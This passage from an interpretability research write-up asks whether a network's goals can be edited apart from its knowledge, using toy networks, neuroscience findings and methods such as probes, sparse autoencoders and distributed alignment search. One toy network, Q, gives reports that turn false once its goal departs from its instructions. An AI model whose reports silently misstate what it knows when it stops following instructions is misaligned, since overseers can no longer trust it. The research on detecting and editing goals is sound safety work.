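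This experiment used two tasks rather than a goal and a body of knowledge, so it can test the inference from mixed neurons to inseparability but cannot show whether goals and knowledge are separable. Saha and colleagues also studied larger models, with weaker tests. In Swin-Base, an image model, they looked for one subspace for an image's content and another for its artistic style. Images that were close together in the style subspace shared a style 16 times as often as images that were close together in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 when they allowed only rotations and 1.1 when they could only sort the existing coordinates into two groups. They found a similar pattern for syntax and meaning in language models. These results show that the information is separable, but they did not remove either subspace and check what the models could still do.

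### Two networks that differ only under an edit

Now give the agent a third coordinate, s, which equals g on every input it ever receives. For example, g might be the goal that the agent pursues and s the goal in its instructions, which it has always followed. Also give it a second output, a report of where the object is. Here are two ways to build it:

| | Action | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Network P | b × g | b |
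| Network Q | b × g | b + (g − s) |

Since g − s is zero on every natural input, P and Q have the same activations, actions and reports on all of them. More recordings would not tell them apart. Neither would a regression of the report on b, g and s, because b + k(g − s) would fit the data equally well for any k.

The networks differ once someone edits the activations. Suppose that b, g and s all start at 1.

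| Edit | Action of both networks | P's report | Q's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right | 1 | 1 |
| Set g to −1 | left | 1 | −1 |
| Set s to −1 | right | 1 | 3 |
| Set g and s to −1 | left | 1 | 1 |

After an edit to g alone, both networks avoid the object. P still reports its position correctly, but Q reports that it is on the left. By this test, the goal is separable from the knowledge in P but not in Q. If we change g and s together, both networks pass the test. This is a case of underdetermination, because complete records of the activations and behaviour are equally compatible with an edit to g that spares the report and with one that corrupts it.

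Whether Q's goals and knowledge are separable depends on what counts as its goal variable. One can argue that it is the pair (g, s), because g and s always change together in normal use. Setting them to different values puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it usually works. But if s holds the agent's instructions, then an agent whose g and s differ has stopped following those instructions. Anyone who relies on the agent's reports would want to know that they become false when this happens.

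Functional separability requires only that some change of goal leaves the knowledge intact, so Q is separable. A researcher who only edited g and saw the report change would have wrongly concluded that Q is not separable.

In a network this small, one could read the weights. Q's report has a weight of 1 on g and −1 on s, whereas P's has a weight of 0 on both. Reading the weights is much harder in a large model, where the two contributions might pass through many layers before they cancel.

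Cancelling pairs like g and s may be common in real models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, which copies part of a network's activation on one input into its run on another. Their argument uses two coordinates. The first differs between the inputs but does not affect later layers. The second can affect the output but is the same for both inputs. Let the activation be (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B.

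1. Copying the whole activation from A to B changes only the coordinate that later layers ignore, so the output stays the same.
2. Copying only the component along (1, 1)/√2 turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second coordinate, which was 0 on both inputs, is now 1, and the output changes.

The layer contributes nothing to the difference between A and B, but someone who saw only the second result could infer that this direction normally carries that difference. Equivalently, there are two directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, whose effects cancel unless an edit changes one without the other. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models on two tasks, identifying which name in a sentence is the indirect object and recalling facts. They argue that most MLP layers between two components that communicate a feature probably contain one.

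Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. This general rule also covers Q, where copying g from an input with the opposite goal changes the report by −2, copying s changes it by 2, and copying both changes it by 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, one learned direction moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most such excesses to the objective that researchers use to find the direction. They also note that other researchers dispute Makelov and colleagues' account of one such case.

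### An agent with a separate goal still needs mixed neurons

So far the agent has multiplied b by g without any account of how. An ordinary MLP layer cannot multiply directly, but two ReLU neurons are enough here:

b × g = ReLU(b + g) + ReLU(−b − g) − 1

The first neuron outputs 2 when the agent wants to approach an object on its right, and the second outputs 2 when the agent wants to avoid an object on its left. In the other two cases, both neurons output 0 and the action is −1. The two ReLU terms add up to |b + g|, so this is the absolute-value circuit that Elhage and colleagues studied in their toy models, applied to the sum of a belief and a goal.

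Both neurons are mixed, and no set of clean neurons in a single layer could replace them. Suppose that every neuron depended on b alone or on g alone. The output would then have the form F(b) + G(g), and it would have to satisfy

F(1) + G(1) = 1 and F(−1) + G(−1) = 1

F(1) + G(−1) = −1 and F(−1) + G(1) = −1

Adding the two equations in the first line gives F(1) + F(−1) + G(1) + G(−1) = 2, but adding those in the second line gives −2 for the same sum, which is impossible. The argument holds however many clean neurons there are. It also holds if only the sign of the output matters, because the sum would then have to be both positive and negative.

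Transformers have other ways to multiply. In a gated MLP, a neuron's value is a product, so one neuron could compute b × g, but that neuron would also be mixed. An attention head could avoid mixed neurons by using g to determine where it attends and copying b from there. The result therefore applies to layers of ordinary neurons but not to every possible design.

This is the exclusive-or problem, which no weighted sum of pure neurons can solve. Tye and colleagues illustrate it with a mouse that smells an unfamiliar fruit on another mouse's breath and later eats only the fruit that matches. One neuron that responds to the smell and another that responds to the fruit are not enough, because the correct choice depends on the combination. With only these two neurons, the activity patterns for the four combinations of smell and fruit form the corners of a flat rectangle. Adding a neuron that mixes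 smell and fruit nonlinearly turns the rectangle into a tetrahedron, and a plane can then separate matches from mismatches. As the number of situations grows, tasks that need such mixing soon outnumber those that don't.

An agent's goals and knowledge can be separable in one part of its network and mixed in another. The two ReLU neurons alone cannot distinguish "on the right, avoid" from "on the left, approach", because both neurons are 0 in both cases. But the residual stream carries b and g past the MLP unchanged. Editing g in the stream before the MLP changes only the goal, which no edit to the two neurons can do.

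Now consider an agent that always approaches berries and avoids wasps. Let k be 1 if the object is a berry and −1 if it is a wasp. The agent's rule is a = b × k, and the same two neurons can compute it. Both b and k are beliefs about the object. The agent's preferences lie in its weights, and it has no coordinate for its goal. We can make it approach wasps and avoid berries by reversing the signs of the output weights and the constant. But no choice of output weights and constant makes it approach both. Both neurons are 0 for a berry on the left and for a wasp on the right, and an agent that approaches both would have to move in opposite directions in those two cases.

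An agent with an editable goal and an agent with fixed habits can have identical mixed neurons. To tell the agents apart, a researcher would need to know what the neurons' inputs represent and what happens when she changes those inputs.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have found similar neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region that matters for planning and switching between tasks. In one experiment, two monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence when it appeared again, and in others to pick out the objects in the right order. Many of the 237 neurons analysed responded to combinations, such as a particular object appearing first, and did so more strongly in the recognition task.

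Of the variables here, the type of task is closest to a goal, and the identities of the objects are closest to knowledge. A classifier could decode both the task type and the object identities from the whole population of neurons with close to 100% accuracy. It could still decode them above chance after the researchers added noise that removed every neuron's average preference for the variable being decoded. A population can therefore carry information about a variable even when no single neuron has an average preference for it.

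When the monkeys got the recall task wrong, the classifier could still read both objects as well as when they got it right, so the memory seemed intact. But the activity patterns spanned fewer dimensions, which the researchers traced to weaker nonlinear mixing. This would be expected if mixed neurons help to combine a memory with a task, as the ReLU neurons combine b with g. But the researchers only recorded these neurons, so the experiment does not establish that the weaker mixing caused the errors.

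*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an even closer parallel to the toy agent. Animals had to combine a remembered cue with what they currently saw to decide whether to turn left or right. The correct direction was the exclusive-or of the two, and some neurons in a network of areas in the back part of the cortex represented it by mixing memory and vision nonlinearly. The researchers also used light to disrupt activity in these areas and found that the animals needed them to choose accurately.

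The extent of this mixing is uncertain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* found only limited nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, though somewhat more in the prefrontal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the monkeys' recorded activity reached the maximum estimated number of dimensions only after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling the recorded neurons.

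The survey adds that researchers who study mixed selectivity, unlike those who study superposition, ask how many dimensions neural activity spans across situations, and that nonlinear mixing increases this number. The comparison with the brain therefore doesn't show that language models mix for the same reasons, but neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to both tasks and memories, and could still read the two separately.

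### How much mixing counts as evidence

Mixed neurons are weak evidence that a network's goals and knowledge are inseparable, because there is little reason to expect them to be much more common in inseparable networks than in separable ones. In the toy agent, only rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees keep the two coordinates unmixed, so a random rotation would almost certainly mix them. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same effect in trained networks. Mixed representations arose there although the task did not favour them, because they are far more likely than pure ones when the inputs and outputs have no structure of their own.

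Other pressures can favour clean neurons. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) proves that networks tend to keep variables in separate neurons if activity cannot be negative and high activity is penalised. In the toy agent, a clean code has to store b + 1 and g + 1 to avoid negative numbers. Each is 0 or 2, so the average of their squares is 2. The mixed code has to store u + 1.41 and v + 1.41, which range from 0 to 2.83 and have an average square of 3. If energy use is proportional to the square of the activity, the mixed code uses 50% more energy. In the paper's experiments, networks that had to compute nonlinear functions still had mixed neurons, although neurons were cleaner in layers closer to the output.

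Both codes represent the same belief and the same goal, and in either code one can edit the belief or the goal without changing the other. A change in energy requirements could therefore turn mixed neurons into neurons that each encode one variable, without making the goal any more separable.

Suppose that 99% of inseparable networks store goals and knowledge in overlapping sets of neurons, and that 95% of separable networks do too. Someone who initially thinks the two kinds of network are equally likely should lower the probability of separability from 50% to 49% after finding an overlap. If they instead find that one set of neurons affects only the goal and a disjoint set affects only the knowledge, they should raise it to 83%, because that result is five times as likely in a separable network. Overlap is therefore much weaker evidence against separability than disjoint sets would be for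 it.

The asymmetry also follows from Saha and colleagues' definitions of the levels of modularity. Sorting neurons into groups is a special case of rotating the space, and a rotation is a special case of an invertible map. Two functions that are separable neuron by neuron are therefore separable at the other levels too, but a rotation or other invertible map may still separate functions that are not, as happened in the tanh networks.

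However, the neurons in each set must also affect what the network does, and their effects must be selective. Network Q has a separate coordinate for each of b, g and s, but changing g alone still corrupts its report.

### Objections

The toy agent makes editing look easier than it is, because the directions for b and g are perpendicular. If they overlap with a cosine of 0.1, flipping the goal from 1 to −1 along its own direction also lowers the reading of b by 0.2. With two variables in two dimensions, a researcher can avoid this by moving the activation at right angles to the direction that later layers use to read b. In superposition, the reading directions usually span the whole space, so any edit changes at least some of the readings. A researcher can keep a chosen set of facts exactly unchanged, but not everything the model knows. Most of these side effects can be small, as the earlier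 estimates of interference suggest. This objection is therefore a good reason to treat separability as a matter of degree and to measure how an edit affects a wide range of knowledge.

Some kinds of mixing also make variables harder to recover when there is noise. The rotation in the toy agent does not, because it preserves lengths. But suppose the agent instead stores 0.6b + 0.4g and 0.4b + 0.6g. Then b is three times the first number minus twice the second, and computing it this way turns independent noise of size 0.1 in each number into noise of about 0.36. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an analysis by Orhan and Ma of this kind of mixing, with all weights positive. In their simulations, it reduced accuracy more than halving every neuron's response did. By contrast, *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*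 says that nonlinear mixed selectivity lets a population represent several variables with minimal interference, so the form of the mixing evidently matters more than its presence.

A different problem arises when someone changes a network by training it instead of editing its activations. Suppose that we train the toy agent to avoid objects and correct only its actions. It could learn to reverse its goal, or it could learn to mistake left for right, because

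b × (−g) = (−b) × g

Training can change an agent's belief and its goal together. Suppose the agent's action is (p × b) × (q × g), where b is its belief about an object's position, g is its goal, and the trainable weights p and q both start at 1. The action then depends on p exactly as it depends on q, so the first training step changes both weights by the same amount. We could prevent this by also training the agent to report the object's position correctly. In a larger network, the same weights may help compute both the belief and the goal from the input, so teaching the network a new fact could alter what it pursues. A network's goal may therefore be separable from its knowledge under a precise edit but not under ordinary training.

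This seriously limits how useful separability is in practice, but mixed coordinates are not the main cause. The confusion between b and g arises even when each has its own coordinate. And plain gradient descent learns the same function from a rotated copy of the network, although Adam does not, as Singh found for rotations inside attention heads.

One could also object that a rotation is too harmless an example, since later layers can undo it. If the agent passes u and v through ReLU and keeps nothing else, it loses information:

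| Belief b | Goal g | ReLU(u) | ReLU(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 (approach) | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 (right) | −1 (avoid) | 1.41 | 0 |
| −1 (left) | 1 (approach) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (left) | −1 (avoid) | 0 | 0 |

The agent's goal can now be read from these two numbers only when it believes that the object is on the right. When it believes that the object is on the left, the numbers no longer carry the goal, so no edit to them could give the agent the opposite goal while it keeps that belief. The objection is correct, because the mixing here is a real computation with lasting consequences. To establish that goals and knowledge are inseparable, one would therefore have to show that the network combines the two variables before a nonlinearity and that no other path carries them separately.

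The most far-reaching objection is that a real network may have no variable like g. Its apparent goal might be a large collection of habits, each tied to a particular kind of situation, like those of the agent that approaches berries and avoids wasps. The toy agent doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that mixed neurons are compatible with a separate goal, not that any trained network has one. The berry-and-wasp agent had only two habits, and its preferences were easy to reverse, though other changes were not easy. In a network with thousands of habits, someone who wanted to change the goal might have to find and rewrite most of them, and each would contain some of the network's knowledge about when to do what.

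However, learning can change whether a variable is tied to particular situations. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed neurons that distinguished between two contexts, which the animals had to recognise from colours. Blue and green marked the contexts in one set of stimuli, and pink and khaki marked them in another. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other (a correlation of −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a classifier trained to distinguish the contexts using one set of colours also worked on the other. The neurons' initially separate responses to the two sets had become a partly shared representation of context, which one could look for and try to change across both sets at once.

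## How to test whether two functions are separable

The toy agent's goal is easy to edit because we know exactly where it is. In a trained network, a researcher first has to find something that might be the goal. She then changes it and checks whether the network pursues the new goal and has kept its earlier knowledge.

### Choosing what to measure

Suppose a language model plays a text game in which a guard stands in one of two rooms. The model's goal is either to find him or to avoid him, and its knowledge is which room he is in. The room it enters depends on both, so reversing the goal has the same effect as reversing the belief, as in the toy agent. The researcher therefore also needs a behaviour that depends only on the knowledge, such as the model's answer when asked where the guard is.

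The researcher also needs tasks that the model can do. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tested Qwen3-8B on pattern puzzles with two possible answers. It got only 54% right before any intervention. Guessing gives 50%, so a low score afterwards would not have shown any damage.

The inputs should include every combination of goal and knowledge. If the guard were in the left room whenever the task was to find him, and in the right room otherwise, we could not determine from the activations whether a difference between them reflected the network's goal or its knowledge of where the guard was.

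### Finding candidate directions

A candidate can be a single direction or a subspace, which is the set of all vectors one can build from a few directions. The subspace's rank is the number of those directions that are independent.

The easiest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for "avoid" from the average activation for "find". For the toy agent that stores u and v, with all four cases equally common, the averages are (−0.71, 0.71) for "find" and (0.71, −0.71) for "avoid". The difference, (−1.41, 1.41), points along the goal's direction. This method needs few examples, so it is a good first attempt when you can write inputs that differ only in the variable of interest. But it also picks up anything else that differs between the two groups of inputs. If the belief and the goal agree in 90% of the inputs instead of 50%, the difference is 2 along the goal's direction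 and 1.6 along the belief's, and adding it to an activation would change both.

A linear probe avoids this problem. It learns weights w and a constant c so that w · h + c predicts the goal from the activation h. In the unbalanced data, the best weights use only the goal's direction, because that direction already predicts the goal perfectly. Probes are a good choice for correlated variables or for scanning many layers quickly. However, weights that are suited to reading a variable may not be suited to changing it.

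Sparse autoencoders are useful when the researcher has no labelled examples or does not know which variables the network uses. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped autoencoder features that became active on the same words in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B. Switching off the group for one country and amplifying the group for another changed which country the model answered about in 96% of cases. Using only the most influential feature for each country worked in 83%. The features' automatic descriptions were a poor guide, since none of the groups found in prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

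Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, is the best choice when the researcher can say in advance what the output should be after an edit. It works as follows:

1. Take a base input and a donor input that differ in the variable, such as "find" and "avoid".
2. Run both up to a chosen layer, which gives the activations h and h′.
3. Replace the part of h that lies in a subspace with the same part of h′: h_new = h + UUᵀ(h′ − h). The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1.
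4. Run the rest of the model. If the subspace holds the goal, the model should now avoid the guard, who is still in the same room.
5. Adjust U to make the predicted output more likely, and repeat with many pairs. The model's own weights stay fixed.

This amounts to learning a rotation of the activation space, swapping the first few rotated coordinates and rotating back. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared this method with simpler ones on Qwen2.5-3B. In the paper's texts, an object can have one colour in reality and another in a painting, and the edit should switch the model's answer to the colour in the painting.

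| Source of the subspace | Rank | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 58% |
| Difference of means | 1 | 58% |
| DAS | 1 | 88% |
| DAS | 2 | 97% |
| DAS | 4 | 100% |

The difference of means did no better than a random direction here. But DAS searches for any direction that produces the desired output, whether or not the network normally uses it, so its results need more checking.

### Intervening on both variables

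Researchers can remove a candidate subspace by setting it to its average value, or replace its value with one from another input. Removal tests whether the network depends on the subspace. Testing separability also requires replacement, because researchers need to check whether the network can use the same knowledge for a new goal, and they cannot check this if they only remove the old goal.

After each edit, the researcher measures both behaviours, because an edit that seems to improve one can damage the other. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) edited language-related subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B while it solved maths problems in eleven languages. One edit raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8%, which looks like better reasoning. But the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct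 and in that language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. A much smaller edit, to a single direction, raised this last share slightly, to 64.2%.

An attempt to change the goal has four possible outcomes:

| Does the model pursue the new goal? | Is its knowledge intact? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The edit changes the goal selectively |
| Yes | No | The subspace carries both, or the edit is too broad |
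| No | Yes | The model doesn't use the subspace, another part compensates, or the edit is too weak |
| No | No | The subspace holds knowledge, or the edit damages the model in general |

If the model pursues the new goal but loses knowledge, other edits are worth trying before concluding that its goals and knowledge are inseparable. In network Q, for example, changing g alone corrupts the report, but changing g and s together does not.

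The researcher then edits the knowledge and checks whether the goal stays the same. If she changes the guard's room in the model's knowledge, a model whose goal is still to find him should go to the new room. One selective edit is not enough to show that the two functions are separable, because one behaviour may be more fragile than the other. Random noise, for example, might ruin a hard task and leave an easy one intact. A double dissociation, in which one edit changes only the goal and another changes only the knowledge, rules out this explanation.

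After removing one function, researchers should check that the other is intact on more than one kind of question. When Deng and colleagues removed the feature groups for countries and their properties, accuracy stayed at 100% on other questions about countries and fell to 93% on translation. Removing the groups for transforming verbs reduced accuracy on every set of questions, to between 63% and 73%.

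### New combinations

A model could pass these tests by storing a separate response for every pair of goal and fact it has encountered. An edit would then switch it from one stored response to another, even though its goals shared no knowledge. To rule this out, the researcher pairs a goal with a fact the model has never used for it. She might edit the model to represent the guard in a new location, then change the task from finding him to avoiding him.

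Deng and colleagues tested whether two edits work together. On a prompt for China's capital, they switched off the features for "China" and "capital" and amplified those for "Nigeria" and "language". The model then output "English". In this test, the requested attribute (capital or language) is the closest thing to a goal, and the country is the closest thing to a piece of knowledge.

| Task | Change the subject | Change the question | Change both |
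|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two edits failed independently, both should succeed in about 0.96 × 0.93 = 89% of cases for countries, which is close to the result. The same calculation gives 74% for translation, so the edits seem to interfere with each other there. However, the model already knew Nigeria's language, so the experiment tests whether edits combine, not whether the model can use a newly learned fact for a new purpose.

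### Comparing with random subspaces

Any large edit can change a model's answers, so a candidate's effect means little without a comparison. The standard control is a random subspace of the same rank, but one random draw is not enough. When Steele and colleagues ran the same steering test with three random directions, the share of answers that switched varied from 2% to 57%. With 20 directions, the rates ranged from 16% to 58%. Their difference-of-means direction reached 48%, which would have looked like a large effect compared with the 2% draw alone but is within the range of the random directions.

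One can express an effect as a share of what is possible beyond chance:

(effect − random) / (maximum − random)

If a subspace switches 80% of answers, random subspaces switch 30%, and the best subspace switches 100%, the score is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

Random subspaces are a weak control for removal experiments. Two random dimensions out of 4,096 contain, on average, about 1/2,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing them usually does almost nothing. Punglia and colleagues found that a probe for language stayed at 100% accuracy after they removed ten random dimensions. Removing the ten directions with the most variance, chosen without language labels, greatly lowered the probe's accuracy in three of four models. A selective effect is therefore more convincing if removing equally active directions does not produce it.

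### An experiment on logical inference

Kean and Boix-Adsera asked whether logical inference is separable from a language model's other abilities. Their main task gives the model a short argument, such as: if the desk is cool, then it is pink; the desk is pink; therefore, the desk is cool. The model answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't, as here. At each of several layers, they searched for a small subspace that would preserve the model's answers if they replaced everything outside it with its average:

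Keep only the subspace: h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation on unrelated text. They then removed the same subspace and kept the rest:

Remove the subspace: h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Two of 4,096 dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, and one of 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Removing them lowered average accuracy on the arguments from 0.99 to 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. It had the same effect on sentence patterns that the search had not used and on arguments made of invented words. It had little effect on factual knowledge, word recall, simple multiplication or a test of resisting distraction. Keeping only the subspace left accuracy on the arguments at 0.99, but the other tasks fell to chance or below.

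This fits the definition of a double dissociation, but the second result is less informative than the first. It is striking that removing one or two dimensions eliminates only inference. Keeping only one or two dimensions deletes nearly the whole activation, so the loss of everything else is unsurprising. It would be more informative to find a small subspace for another function, such as factual recall, and show that removing it spares inference. Kean and Boix-Adsera also report no comparison with random or equally active subspaces.

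It is also unclear what the edit removed. A single direction can encode the verdict "valid" or "invalid", but it is unlikely to contain the computation that produces it. Probes could read the verdict almost perfectly at about these layers, so the edit may have erased a conclusion that earlier layers had already reached. That would still be a selective effect, but it would show that the result of inference is separable, not the ability to infer. Both edits reduced accuracy on PrOntoQA, a set of deduction questions that can need several steps, so neither the subspace nor everything outside it is enough on its own for such questions.

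The logic task and many of the other tasks used the answers 1 and 2, so removing the logic subspace might have impaired only the model's ability to output those digits. To check this, the researchers asked the same factual questions with the answers A and B. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, removing the subspace reduced accuracy to 0% with the digits but did no harm with the letters, so the subspace there controlled which digit the model would output. At layer 22, the model could still answer factual questions with 1 and 2 after the removal, so the loss of inference was not just a loss of the digits.

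### An experiment on reporting a fact and using it

Steele and colleagues also tested whether a model's report of a fact is separable from its use of that fact. A text gives an object's colour and the rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. They used DAS to find one subspace that changes the model's answer about the colour and another that changes its answer about the recipient, then measured how each affected both answers.

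| Model | Subspace trained to change | Colour answers changed | Recipient answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | Recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The researchers call the result on Qwen clean and the one on Falcon3 less so. The results differ only in the effect of the colour subspace, which never changed the recipient on Qwen but did so about half the time on Falcon3. The reverse effect occurred about equally often in both models, so even Qwen's dissociation is imperfect. Each rate comes from a single DAS training run, and this test did not include a random subspace for comparison. The experiment could not test a third model, Pythia-2.8b, because that model could not apply the rule.

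In Qwen, an edit can make the model call a blue cup red but still send it to Anna, as if it were blue. The edit changes the colour the model reports but not the colour it acts on. A researcher who wants to change a belief should therefore check that both change together, because someone who believed the cup was red would send it to Ben. Similarly, in the guard game, asking the model where the guard is may not reveal the belief that guides its movements. It is safer to add a second task that uses the belief, such as leaving a note in the room next to the guard's.

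The choice of layer may also explain part of the result. The researchers intervened at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, so the two subspaces may hold two answers that the model has already computed. In Falcon3 they intervened much earlier, at layer 13 of 22, where a change of colour has more chance to affect the recipient.

### Perpendicular subspaces can still interact

The colour and recipient subspaces were nearly perpendicular in both models, with an average cosine of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3. Intervening on the colour subspace still changed the recipient in 49% of cases in Falcon3. The angle between two subspaces therefore does not determine whether their functions are independent.

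Two subspaces can also have a low average cosine even if they nearly share a few directions. To compare them, researchers find the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the next closest pair at right angles to the first, and so on. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found one eight-dimensional subspace for beliefs that a text states and another for beliefs the model must infer from what a character saw. Three pairs of directions had cosines between 0.53 and 0.59 and the other five were below 0.1, so the average was below 0.3. But in the models without instruction training, each subspace could control the other kind of belief at 74% to 97% of its full strength. Researchers should therefore report the individual angles and, more importantly, measure the effect of each subspace on the other behaviour.

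### Information that the network does not use

A probe may find information that plays no part in the behaviour under study. Steele and colleagues gave models texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. In one model, a probe on the colour words could tell with 100% accuracy whether a colour came from the belief or from reality. But a subspace at those words controlled answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so the probe's accuracy did not show that the model keeps the two apart there.

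The choice between them depended on two other subspaces at the end of the question. One made the model answer with the believed colour and the other with the real one, and each had at most 28% as much effect on the other's task as on its own. Before testing models from two further families, the researchers decided to count anything above 30% as a failure, so that they could not choose a limit to suit the result.

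Researchers usually respond to this problem by intervening on the model, but an intervention also supports only a limited claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three kinds of evidence. A probe shows that an activation and a behaviour are correlated. An edit shows how changing the activation affects behaviour over the prompts tested. Establishing what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an untested edit takes a third kind of evidence, which neither probes nor edits provide. An effective edit also does not show that the edited subspace is the only mechanism, or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

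### Information that survives removal

Suppose a network stores the same goal in three coordinates and a probe reads only the first. Erasing the first coordinate makes that probe fail, but a new probe can still read the goal from the second.

Punglia and colleagues found this on a large scale. They estimated the subspaces in which activations differ between translations of the same maths problem, removed them from the activations of four models, and tested whether probes could still identify the problem's language. At selected layers, the accuracy of probes trained before the removal fell to between 24% and 36% in three models but stayed at 95% in the fourth. Probes trained after the removal scored above 99.7% in every setting. At the layers where the subspaces fitted worst, ten dimensions captured less than half of the variation between translations, and the rest was enough to tell eleven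 languages apart.

A researcher can check whether she has erased a variable by training a new probe after every removal. If the new probe succeeds, she can't say that the variable is gone. She may still have separated two behaviours, because the network may not use the remaining information. But a model that still holds information about its old goal might recover that goal with further training, which matters if the edit was meant to remove it permanently.

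### Dormant pathways

An edit that works through a normally inactive route, like the one in the earlier two-coordinate example, can look exactly like an edit that works through the route the network normally uses. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit affects the output in normal use, because the first isn't used to compute it and the second is always 0.

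Suppose the input is 1 and we copy the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with the input 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would have given the same output, although this edit did not change that unit.

To detect this, one removes the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeats the test. Here that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so copying it has no effect. Makelov and colleagues did the same in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to choose between two names. They measured how far each edit reduced the model's preference for the correct name. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

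| What they copied | One MLP's neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the part that later layers ignore, and copying all the neurons slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, all three edits worked. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later layers. The residual stream is a safer place to search because it has no such spare dimensions and, at a given position, everything from earlier layers has to pass through it. In the MLP, the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

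In the three-unit network, whether a direction counts as genuine or illusory depends partly on the basis used to describe the hidden units, because rotating the units can swap the two directions' roles. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them.

Another check is to remove the subspace while the model processes ordinary text, which should have no effect if the pathway is dormant. Steele and colleagues removed the subspaces that select between belief and reality in OLMo-2-7B. Accuracy fell from 0.956 to 0 on questions about beliefs and from 1.000 to 0.022 on questions about reality. Removing random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect, so the model relies on these directions in normal use.

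### Maps that can fit anything

DAS allows only rotations. One could instead let it learn any invertible map, in case the network stores its variables along curves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this would make the test uninformative. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some such map will match the two, so every such network would count as having a separable goal. The main assumption is that different inputs always give different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can rearrange the activations until the chosen coordinates behave as the algorithm requires.

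The problem also arises in practice. Researchers used flexible maps to match an algorithm for choosing between two names to language models with random, untrained weights, which could not do the task. After edits, the models' answers still agreed with the algorithm 100% of the time.

One partial reply is to allow only rotations. In a model with 410 million parameters, the match from linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only after full training. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this restriction formally, and linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model itself solved the task. Another partial reply is to test on unfamiliar material. Even the flexible maps failed when the test used names that had not appeared in training. Running the whole search on an untrained copy of the network is also a useful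 control, because if a goal looks separable there, the search must have produced that result.

Steele and colleagues add that a subspace that merely fits its training data should not work in other settings. They trained a subspace on hypothetical statements and applied it unchanged to beliefs, paintings and statements about the past. Across such transfers in three models, it achieved between 71% and 89% of the possible increase in effect over random subspaces.

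Searching too narrow a set of maps can also mislead. If a network stores its goal nonlinearly, a search over rotations may miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the goal is inseparable from the knowledge. Researchers should therefore report which maps the search allowed, whether or not they find the two separable.

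## What tests have found about goals and knowledge

Each study below covers only part of the test of separability, which requires changing both the goal and the knowledge of a single network. Researchers have moved an agent's target, rewritten its plan, steered the character of language models and removed coordinates that predict success. Some of these experiments edit something other than a goal.

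### Moving a target in a maze

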